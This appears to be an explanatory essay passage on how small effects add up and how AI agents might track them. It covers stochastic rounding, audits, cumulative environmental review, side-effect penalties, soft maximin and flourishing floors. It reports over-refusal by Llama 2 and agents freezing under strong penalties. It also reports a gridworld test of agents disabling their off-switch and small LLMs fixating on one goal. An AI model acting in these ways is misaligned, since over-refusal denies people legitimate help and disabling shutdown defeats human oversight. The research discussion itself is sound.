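Stochastic rounding, which also worked for the 60 minor values, needs no balance. With a cutoff of 1, it records an effect of 0.3 as 1 three times in ten and as 0 otherwise. Splitting the effect into three effects of 0.1 doesn't change the average recorded total, so the method passes the splitting test.

Gupta, Agrawal and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Learning with Limited Numerical Precision*, used stochastic rounding to train neural networks with 16-bit numbers instead of the usual 32-bit ones. Ordinary rounding reduced small adjustments to zero, and one network for recognising handwritten digits failed to learn. With stochastic rounding, the same network misread 0.83 percent of the digits, compared with 0.77 percent using 32-bit numbers. In a simpler network, however, even stochastic rounding lost information when the numbers had fewer than 8 bits after the point.

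Recording effects at random adds variance. Each entry for an effect of 0.3 has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the typical error after T decisions is √(0.21 × T). That is about 4.6 units after 100 decisions, when the true total is 30, and about 46 after 10,000, when it is 3,000. The error grows more slowly than the total. Rare or very small effects are harder to record this way. If an effect of 0.01 happens 100 times, there is a 37 percent chance that the record shows nothing.

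*What is New in Stochastic Rounding* (El Arar, Fasi and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent AI chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Google support stochastic rounding. Developers use it for gradients, where errors in the same direction would add up. They generally don't use it when the network is calculating its outputs, because ordinary rounding is more accurate for a single number and the extra noise would disrupt training. Some hardware with stochastic rounding still has a size cutoff. When Graphcore's chips convert numbers to a 16-bit format, they turn anything below 2⁻²⁵ into zero.

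Stochastic rounding doesn't save much attention, because someone has to estimate the effect as 0.3 before rounding it. A random audit does save attention. An auditor could estimate the effects of one decision in ten, chosen at random, and multiply each result by ten. This table compares the methods when every decision has an effect of 0.3:

| Method | Share of effects estimated | Typical error after 100 decisions | Typical error after 10,000 decisions |
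|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cutoff of 1 | All | 30 | 3,000 |
| Running balance | All | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |
| Stochastic rounding | All | 4.6 | 46 |
| Audit of one in ten | A tenth | 9 | 90 |

The audit can be more accurate if the auditor also counts the decisions and multiplies that number by the average audited effect. If individual effects typically differ from 0.3 by 0.1, auditing 1,000 of 10,000 decisions would give a total with a typical error of about 30. The auditor assumes the usual amount for each unexamined effect, as Gabaix's shopper does for the price of bread. Harm is also harder to hide, since nobody knows in advance which decisions the auditor will choose.

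Stich and colleagues analysed a similar method for gradients, in which a machine sends a random selection of adjustments and scales them up. If it sends one in ten, training may need about ten times as many steps. Carrying the unsent adjustments forward removes this slowdown in the long run, but an auditor can't carry skipped effects forward because nobody has estimated them.

### Reviewing the total

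Another way to save attention is to ignore small effects as they happen and measure their total at intervals, as companies do with long-running holdout groups. Suppose ten projects a year each drain 0.9 percent of a marsh's original area, and an agency treats anything below 1 percent as minor. After six years, 54 percent of the marsh would be gone, though the agency had treated every project as minor. An annual survey would show a 9 percent loss after the first year, without anyone estimating each project's effect.

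American environmental law once required a version of this. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions, such as issuing permits and funding projects. In 1978 the White House Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) issued regulations requiring agencies to consider each project's effects together with those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable projects, whoever carried them out. CEQ recognised that serious harm can come from actions that are "individually minor but collectively significant".

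These reviews took place when someone proposed a project, not at regular intervals. They informed decisions, but the act doesn't require any particular outcome, so an agency could find that a marsh was disappearing and still approve the next canal.

The record of these reviews is disputed. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court complained that agencies afraid of lawsuits were taking longer over environmental reviews in general and writing longer reports. The Animal Welfare Institute, an advocacy group, argued that repealing the regulations would itself cause more lawsuits and delays and make agencies less likely to assess harm properly. Neither argument shows how often a review of combined effects changed a decision. A fairer test would compare how quickly similar marshes or forests shrank with and without such reviews.

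The legal requirement is now much weaker. CEQ dropped cumulative effects from its regulations in 2020 and restored them in 2022. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 order that had told CEQ to issue binding regulations. CEQ then withdrew all its regulations, and the National Law Review reports that the withdrawal took effect on April 11, 2025. CEQ made the withdrawal final in a rule on January 8, 2026 (Federal Register, 2026).

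Agencies now write their own procedures, but the act still applies. In *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act*, a CEQ memorandum from February, Scarlett (2025) pointed out that the act never uses the term "cumulative effects". The act requires agencies to consider reasonably foreseeable effects, whether or not anyone calls them cumulative. Scarlett issued new guidance in September that, according to Harvard EELP's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*, says agencies need not analyse the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place. Separate projects of this kind would destroy the marsh in the example.

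The act allows an agency to review a whole programme once and rely on that review for five years, after which the agency must check that the analysis is still valid. An agency that used this option to measure the state of a whole marsh would come close to reviewing the total effect periodically.

### Applying the methods to an AI agent

Error feedback and stochastic rounding are arithmetic methods. Using them to track an AI agent's effects on privacy or quiet is an analogy, and their convergence theorems do not show that it would work.

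Suppose an agent that books travel must ask its user before revealing anything with a sensitivity score of 1 or more. It gives an airline the user's phone number, a hotel the user's dietary needs and a tour company the user's age, each with a score of 0.3. Under a plain cutoff the agent would never ask about disclosures this small, but with a running balance it would ask before a fourth disclosure with the same score, because that would bring the total to 1.2.

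The balance is accurate only if the scores are. If the agent scores every disclosure at 0.2 when the right figure is 0.3, it will ask before the fifth disclosure instead of the fourth, and if it scores them all at zero, it will never ask. *Stochastic-Sign SGD for Federated Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (2020) found a related problem in gradient compression. Error feedback did not always improve training, and the paper suggested that error feedback may carry wrong totals into later steps. Random errors in the scores would also cause false alarms. If the true effects were zero but the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, the balance would pass 1 in either direction about every 15 decisions.

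Adding up the scores also assumes that the effects are additive. A birth date, a postcode and a job title may each reveal little but together identify one person. Other effects fade, so the balance should also shrink over time. If half of a disturbance wears off before the next one, a series of disturbances of 0.3 will never build up to more than 0.6. If only a tenth wears off each time, the balance will still pass 1 at the fourth disturbance.

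Separate balances cause a further problem when many copies of an agent are running. If a million copies each have an unreported balance of 0.9 on the same value, a total of 900,000 units goes unreported. A shared balance would solve this, but for a value such as privacy it might require collecting the information that the agents are supposed to protect.

None of these methods can track a value that nobody has listed. A random audit might reveal such a value if the auditor asks people open questions about what has changed, instead of filling in a form with fixed headings.

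Irreversible losses need stricter treatment, because an agent may total them correctly but too late to prevent them. Suppose a town square has four old trees, felling each one scores 0.3, and the cutoff is again 1. An agent that updates its total after each felling will reach 0.9 with one tree left, and will pass the cutoff only when that tree is gone. If it adds the proposed loss before acting, it will save the last tree but not the other three. The cutoff has to be low enough, compared with what remains, that the agent asks before felling the first tree.

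## Acting when every option harms some value

An agent that stops to ask before cutting down a tree protects something irreplaceable. But if it stopped for every value that an act might slightly harm, it would do almost nothing. Suppose an agent checks each act against 100 values and rejects the act if it fails any of them. If an act satisfies each value with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others, only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, of acts pass. Only about one in 23,000 plans that need ten such acts would pass.

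This result may be too pessimistic because it assumes that harms to different values are independent. If the same few acts harmed every value, 99 percent of acts would pass. Having alternatives also helps, because with ten independent ways of doing each thing, at least one would pass 99 percent of the time. But alternatives usually share faults. For example, a delivery lorry makes noise on every route. And if doing nothing also harms some value, an agent that applies its vetoes to inaction as well as action may have no permitted option.

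Designers could allow a veto only when the loss exceeds some minimum size. The agent could then act, but this would bring back the cutoff for small effects, and 60 losses just below the minimum would not trigger a veto.

Early chatbots had a milder version of this problem. Röttger and colleagues (2023) found in *XSTest* that Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of harmless questions that were worded like dangerous ones. An example is asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Llama 2 is out of date, but any system that refuses to answer because of a single suspicious feature will make similar mistakes.

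### The paralysis argument

Some moral theories seem to require people to do almost nothing, even without vetoes. Non-consequentialists hold that the morality of an act depends on more than its consequences, and most think that reasons against harming someone are stronger than reasons to provide an equal benefit. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue that this asymmetry, combined with ordinary facts about cause and effect, would require people to do as little as possible.

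One of their examples is driving to the supermarket. The trip slightly delays other people, some of whom were going to conceive a child that day. A difference of a few milliseconds is likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg, so the trip may cause a different person to be born. Everything that person does, including having children, then results partly from the trip. Some of the people who exist because of it will cause fatal crashes, and some who would otherwise have existed would have caused others. Over time, the trip could cause and prevent thousands or even millions of deaths. The driver has no reason to expect it to cause more deaths than it prevents, or fewer.

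MacAskill and Mogensen compare this to a sealed box of enchanted dice. Anyone who shakes the box gains a dollar. A low roll saves a life and a high roll kills someone, with roughly equal chances. They think most non-consequentialists would refuse to shake it, because the chance of saving a life does not make up for the chance of killing.

Suppose the supermarket trip will eventually cause 1,000 deaths and prevent 1,000. If the two count equally, they cancel, and the driver can decide based on whether the groceries are worth the trip. If causing a death counts twice as much as preventing one, the trip scores −1,000. Staying at home also affects who dies, but MacAskill and Mogensen argue that someone who sits still merely allows those deaths, which non-consequentialists consider less serious than causing them.

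The same asymmetry would affect the example of the 60 minor values. When gains and losses of 0.02 are equally likely, they mostly cancel, so a proposal that adds 1 unit to the main value is worth approving. If losses count three times as much as gains, the minor effects add up to 0.6 − 1.8 = −1.2 on average, and the proposal scores −0.2. An agent that gives losses extra weight can therefore reject harmless proposals because they have many small effects.

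One reply applies the stronger rule against harm only to harms that people intend or use as a means to their goals. *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) credits this suggestion to David O'Brien. This restriction clears the driver, who does not intend any crashes. But most non-consequentialists also want to forbid running over one person on the way to rescuing five, and the restriction weakens the case against doing so because that death is a side effect too.

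*The Paralysis of Deontology?* suggests that intuitions about such cases mostly follow salience. The person on the road is visible, while the victims of crashes a century from now are unknown. Salience may explain why a trip to the supermarket seems harmless, but it does not justify giving the visible victim more weight. If intuitions do follow salience, they are probably least reliable for the diffuse effects that cutoffs tend to drop.

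MacAskill and Mogensen think the most promising way to avoid paralysis is to accept a very demanding duty to improve the long-term future. Designers of AI agents have an easier option, which is to have the agent weigh unforeseeable harms and benefits equally, so that they cancel, and give extra weight only to harms it can foresee. The agent would still consider unforeseeable effects, and evidence that harms were more common than benefits among them would change its decision. A strict non-consequentialist would object that this gives up the asymmetry between harms and benefits where it has the largest consequences.

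### Penalties for side effects

A more practical approach is to penalize an agent for the changes it causes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem shows why an agent should leave alone whatever its objective omits, but nobody can list everything an objective omits. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes attainable utility preservation (AUP), which does not need such a list.

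The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. The agent pays a penalty whenever an act changes how well it could pursue those goals if it tried. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, so even random goals give the agent a reason to avoid it. In situation s, the agent scores an act a as

reward(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

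where ∅ means doing nothing, Qᵢ is the most that the agent could expect to score on auxiliary goal i from then on, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing by the second sum keeps the penalty comparable across situations.

In one test, an agent on a small grid earns 1 point for reaching a goal square, but a crate is in the way. The shortest route pushes the crate into a corner, where nobody can get it out. A slightly longer route leaves the crate where the agent could retrieve it.

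Suppose there are four auxiliary goals and the agent could score 10 on each if it did nothing now. Trapping the crate lowers one of these scores by 6 and another by 4, a total change of 10 out of 40, or 0.25. Moving the crate aside changes each score by 0.5, a total of 2 out of 40, or 0.05. At the default λ of 0.67, the penalties are about 0.17 and 0.03. Moving the crate aside makes the route a few steps longer, but the delay reduces the reward by less than 0.01, so the agent takes the longer route. In the real test, five random auxiliary goals were enough to produce this behaviour.

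The main alternative, relative reachability, came from the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna and colleagues. It penalises an agent for making possible states of the world harder to reach. Turner and colleagues compared the original version with AUP and with an ordinary agent that had no penalty:

| What the agent should avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trapping a crate in a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes |
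| Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling its own off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back in danger | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Relative reachability fails the off-switch test because it penalises only decreases in the states an agent can reach. An agent that disables its off-switch can reach more states than one that people have shut down, so it receives no penalty. AUP also penalises increases in what the agent can do. A version that predicted several steps ahead passed the test, but a simpler version that looked only one step ahead failed.

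The result of the vase test depends on the baseline, the imagined course of events against which a method measures change. Relative reachability compared the world with one in which the agent had never acted, where the vase would have fallen off a conveyor belt and broken. The unbroken vase kept counting as a side effect, so the agent collected its reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt. AUP avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used the same baseline and also counted increases.

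Relative reachability is harder to scale, though, because it calculates how easily the agent can get from every state to every other. A world with a million states has a trillion such pairs. AUP needs only an estimate for each auxiliary goal.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP on SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. It uses the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earned points for building or removing certain patterns. Its objective ignored the green cells it might destroy along the way, and the researchers measured side effects by the damage to those cells. They gave the agent a single auxiliary goal, which a program derived from what the agent saw while moving at random.

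This table compares AUP with the same training method without a penalty:

| Task | Points earned | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove patterns | About the same | About 75% |

AUP reduced side effects in all four tasks and lowered the score in only one. A simpler penalty for any change to the grid reduced side effects more than AUP did in some tasks where little changed by itself. But when new cells appeared at random, the agent with that penalty usually wandered without earning points.

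### How a penalty can freeze or mislead an agent

If λ is too high, the agent stops doing its task. In the small grids, reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent cannot pursue any auxiliary goal. This makes the penalty for finishing as large as it can be and reduces the net reward from 1 to 1 − λ, which is 0.33 at the default setting. When λ was above 1, the penalty exceeded the reward, and the agent never reached the goal. In SafeLife, the agent became more cautious at a λ of 0.5 and stopped moving at higher settings.

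Turner and colleagues suggest that designers start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. This is safer than starting low, but the result depends on what the designers consider useful. An agent that is safe on one task also may not be safe on the next. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) objects that AUP provides no principled way to choose λ to meet a safety target and no guarantee about how often the agent will violate one.

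Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) points out that this baseline does not penalize an agent for side effects that would also have occurred if it had done nothing. A car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing, and compared with a crash, spilling coffee over the seats changes very little. A better baseline for the car would be to keep following the road, but someone would have to define an equivalent baseline for every task.

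Attainable utility preservation (AUP) has no cutoff, so it counts small changes. An act that lowers the attainable score on each of 60 auxiliary goals by 0.02 adds 1.2 to the sum of absolute changes, as does one that raises 30 of the scores by 0.02 and lowers the other 30 by the same amount. The agent therefore avoids harmless or helpful changes as strongly as harmful ones.

The penalty can also miss harm that leaves no lasting trace, because it measures what the agent could do later, not what people experience now. An agent that plays music at midnight wakes the whole street but remains just as able to keep the next night quiet, so it could do this every night with almost no penalty. AUP is better suited to preventing irreversible damage, such as felling the trees in the square, than to protecting values eroded by brief disturbances.

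### Sums, floors and soft maximin

When designers know which values are at stake, they can put them in the objective directly, but they still have to choose how to combine them. Suppose a town is considering a late market. It scores trade and quiet as changes from today and gives them equal weight:

| Option | Trade | Quiet | Sum | Floor of −0.4 on each value | Soft maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
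| Every night | +8 | −2 | 6.0 | Not allowed | −4.2 |
| Weekends only | +3 | −0.5 | 2.5 | Not allowed | 0.7 |
| No late market | 0 | 0 | 0 | Allowed | 0 |

The sum favours a market every night, because a large gain in trade can make up for any loss of quiet. The floor allows only the status quo. Lowering it to −1 would allow the weekend market, and lowering it to −2 would allow the market every night, so the result depends almost entirely on where the town puts the floor.

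The last column uses a method from Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*. A strict maximin rule looks only at whichever value is doing worst. Soft maximin gives that value priority without ignoring the others. It transforms each value's score x and then adds up the results:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is positive, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

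Each extra unit of gain adds less than the one before, and each extra unit of loss subtracts more. The gain of 8 in trade counts as 2.2, while the loss of 2 in quiet counts as 6.4. The weekend market ranks first because its loss is still small.

Smith and colleagues wanted to avoid thresholds partly because Vamplew and colleagues had found that agents with a safety threshold sometimes stopped doing anything useful when the risk of crossing it was high. Soft maximin learned faster than the threshold method in three of four small grid tasks. When an agent had to deliver breakable bottles, for example, its average score during learning was 6.5 with soft maximin, 1.8 with a threshold and 1.5 with a plain sum. In a crate-pushing task, however, soft maximin averaged −10.3 and the threshold method averaged 10.8.

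Soft maximin is also sensitive to the units of measurement. If the town measured quiet in units a tenth as large, the weekend market's loss of 0.5 would become a loss of 5, and its score would fall from 0.7 to about −146. With a plain sum, a smaller weight on quiet would correct for the change. Smith and colleagues saw a less extreme version of this effect when they multiplied the penalty for dropped bottles by 100. The average score with soft maximin fell from 6.5 to −3.5.

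Soft maximin counts small losses almost in full but shrinks large gains. A loss of 0.02 scores about −0.0202, while a gain of 1 scores only 0.69. If a proposal gains 1 on the main value and loses 0.02 on each of 60 minor values, its total score is about −0.52, and the rule correctly rejects it. With 40 minor values, the total is −0.11, so the rule still rejects the proposal even though it is worth +0.2.

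Soft maximin can still fail the splitting test. Suppose the town introduces the nightly market in ten equal steps, each adding 0.8 to trade and taking 0.2 from quiet. Each step scores ln(1.8) + 1 − e^0.2, or about 0.37, so the rule approves all ten, even though it rejected the same plan as a single proposal. Applying the formula to running totals instead of separate steps fixes this inconsistency. The score is then 0.37 after one step, 0.46 after two and 0.40 after three, so the town would stop after the second.

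### Language models that forget to balance

Language models don't apply a formula like this unless someone instructs them to, so researchers have to test how well they balance goals. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in long runs with very simple rules. Each model did every test ten times, for 100 steps per run, and saw its rewards during the run.

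In one test, two models each had to keep two independent quantities near their targets while both quantities fluctuated at random, much as a body regulates temperature and blood sugar. Too much of either quantity was as bad as too little. Both models handled a single quantity well but often failed with two. In one run, GPT-4o mini began adding more and more to the second quantity around step 31. By step 99, it was adding 325 units at a time, and the quantity was 10,984 units above its target.

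In another test, the model could collect up to 10 units per step, divided between two goals with diminishing returns. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku split the units fairly evenly at first but gave all 10 to the first goal from step 11 onwards. It finished with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other. The total is the same as for 615 units of each. If each goal were worth the square root of its units, the uneven result would be worth 45.2 and the even one 49.6.

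Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that developers add rewards together in training, which gives a model little reason to balance them. They did not test this explanation, and they also suggest that the models may have been copying their own recent actions. Explicitly telling the models to balance the goals helped considerably, but GPT-4o mini still abandoned one goal within six steps in one run with this hint.

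*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a later summary by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, gives a slightly milder version of the result for the two quantities. The models often pushed one quantity far too high but only sometimes neglected the other, and some runs went well to the end. Each test had only ten runs, and newer models have long since replaced the two tested, so the results show that this kind of failure can happen but not how common it is today. Many of the failures began only after a period of balanced behaviour, which is a good reason to test agents over long runs.

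### A floor that acts too late

*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) proposes combining a weighted sum with floors. Organisations would judge AI systems by their effect on six dimensions of well-being: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. They would normally approve a system only if its total effect is positive, no important dimension falls below an agreed threshold, and no affected group suffers an unacceptable loss. The result should also hold under different assumptions, and the system should do at least as well as any feasible alternative.

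These conditions would prevent a single system from sacrificing people's relationships for profit, but they protect less well against repeated small declines. Suppose the six dimensions of well-being have equal weight, each starts at 100, and the floor is 80. A company introduces a series of AI systems that each raise financial well-being by 3 points and lower relational and spiritual well-being by 1 point each. If no better alternatives exist, the first 20 systems all pass, and relational and spiritual well-being both fall to 80.

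The floor then stops the twenty-first system, which is better than having no floor. But it does not slow the decline before that point, and afterwards it vetoes any system that lowers either dimension, however large the benefits. If many dimensions reached their floors, the agent or company would be close to the situation with 100 vetoes.

The outcome also depends on the starting point for each comparison. If the company allowed a drop of up to 5 points per system, measured from the level just before each launch, a series of 1-point losses would never trigger the rule. In Ruan and colleagues' example, a company redesigning its jobs avoids this problem by testing the revised plan against the original baseline. The company launching the systems would also need surveys accurate enough to detect a 1-point change, or it might record no decline at all.

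A geometric mean would react earlier. It multiplies the six scores and takes the sixth root, so the same loss matters more when a dimension's score is already low. Ruan and colleagues mention that the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which scores chatbots' answers, uses one so that strength in one area cannot hide weakness in another. In this example, the geometric mean would rise with each of the first 11 systems and fall with the twelfth, so both declining dimensions would stop at 89 instead of 80. The company could still approve a later system with large enough benefits.

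### Options on a par

All these formulas produce a ranking, even for options that seem impossible to rank. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that some options are on a par, meaning that neither is better but they are not equal. Wu used this idea to defend limited aggregation. If the weekend market and the quiet square were equal in value, adding one good stall would make the market better than the square. If the council still finds that neither option is better after adding the stall, the two were not equal to begin with.

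A range of weights can roughly represent this. Suppose reasonable people think a unit of quiet is worth between 2 and 10 units of trade. The weekend market gains 3 units of trade and loses 0.5 of quiet, so its net value lies between +2 and −2. Adding a stall worth 0.1 changes the range to between +2.1 and −1.9, which still doesn't settle the question. An agent with a single weight of 6 would have scored the market at zero without the stall, so the stall would have decided the matter. An agent with the range could explain the conflict and let the council choose.

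Small losses still matter even if some options are on a par. If two markets are identical except that one closes ten minutes earlier and is therefore quieter, the quieter one is better at every weight in the range. A small difference settles a choice unless larger differences point in opposite directions.

An agent that chooses freely between options on a par can end up with something worse than it started with, like a lawyer who leaves for music and later returns to a slightly worse law job. To prevent this, the agent can remember the options it has passed up and refuse any new option that is clearly worse than one of them. This takes a little record-keeping but doesn't require the agent to rank every option.

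### Written instructions to weigh values

Developers of general-purpose models also rely on judgement, because they cannot write a formula for every request. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to weigh considerations such as privacy, creative expression, personal autonomy and protection from harm, without ranking them strictly. Anthropic also counts an unhelpful answer as a real loss instead of a safe default. In its Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, OpenAI discourages needless refusals and asks agents to limit their side effects and favour reversible steps.

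Anthropic's constitution for Claude includes a few absolute prohibitions, such as never helping anyone build biological weapons. These work as vetoes, but they don't conflict with each other because they restrict only Claude's own actions, so Claude can obey all of them at once by declining. That would not be true if the constitution also required Claude to prevent every attack with such weapons. Because the list is short and covers only catastrophic acts, the vetoes rarely block anything useful, and Claude can weigh ordinary harms against other considerations.

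Weighing has its own risks. A model can give privacy some weight in every conversation and still decide against it every time, and no rule would show that anything was wrong. Judging the model's answers as a policy and adding up the small losses both help, but the model also has to apply its values in situations its training did not cover.

Testing a model on ethical dilemmas can't fully show whether it ignores small harms, because the conflict in a dilemma is obvious. An agent that makes 200 routine travel bookings may never face a dilemma, yet each booking may reveal slightly more about its user than necessary. To find out whether the agent protects privacy, a developer would have to let it make all 200 bookings and check how much it disclosed in total.
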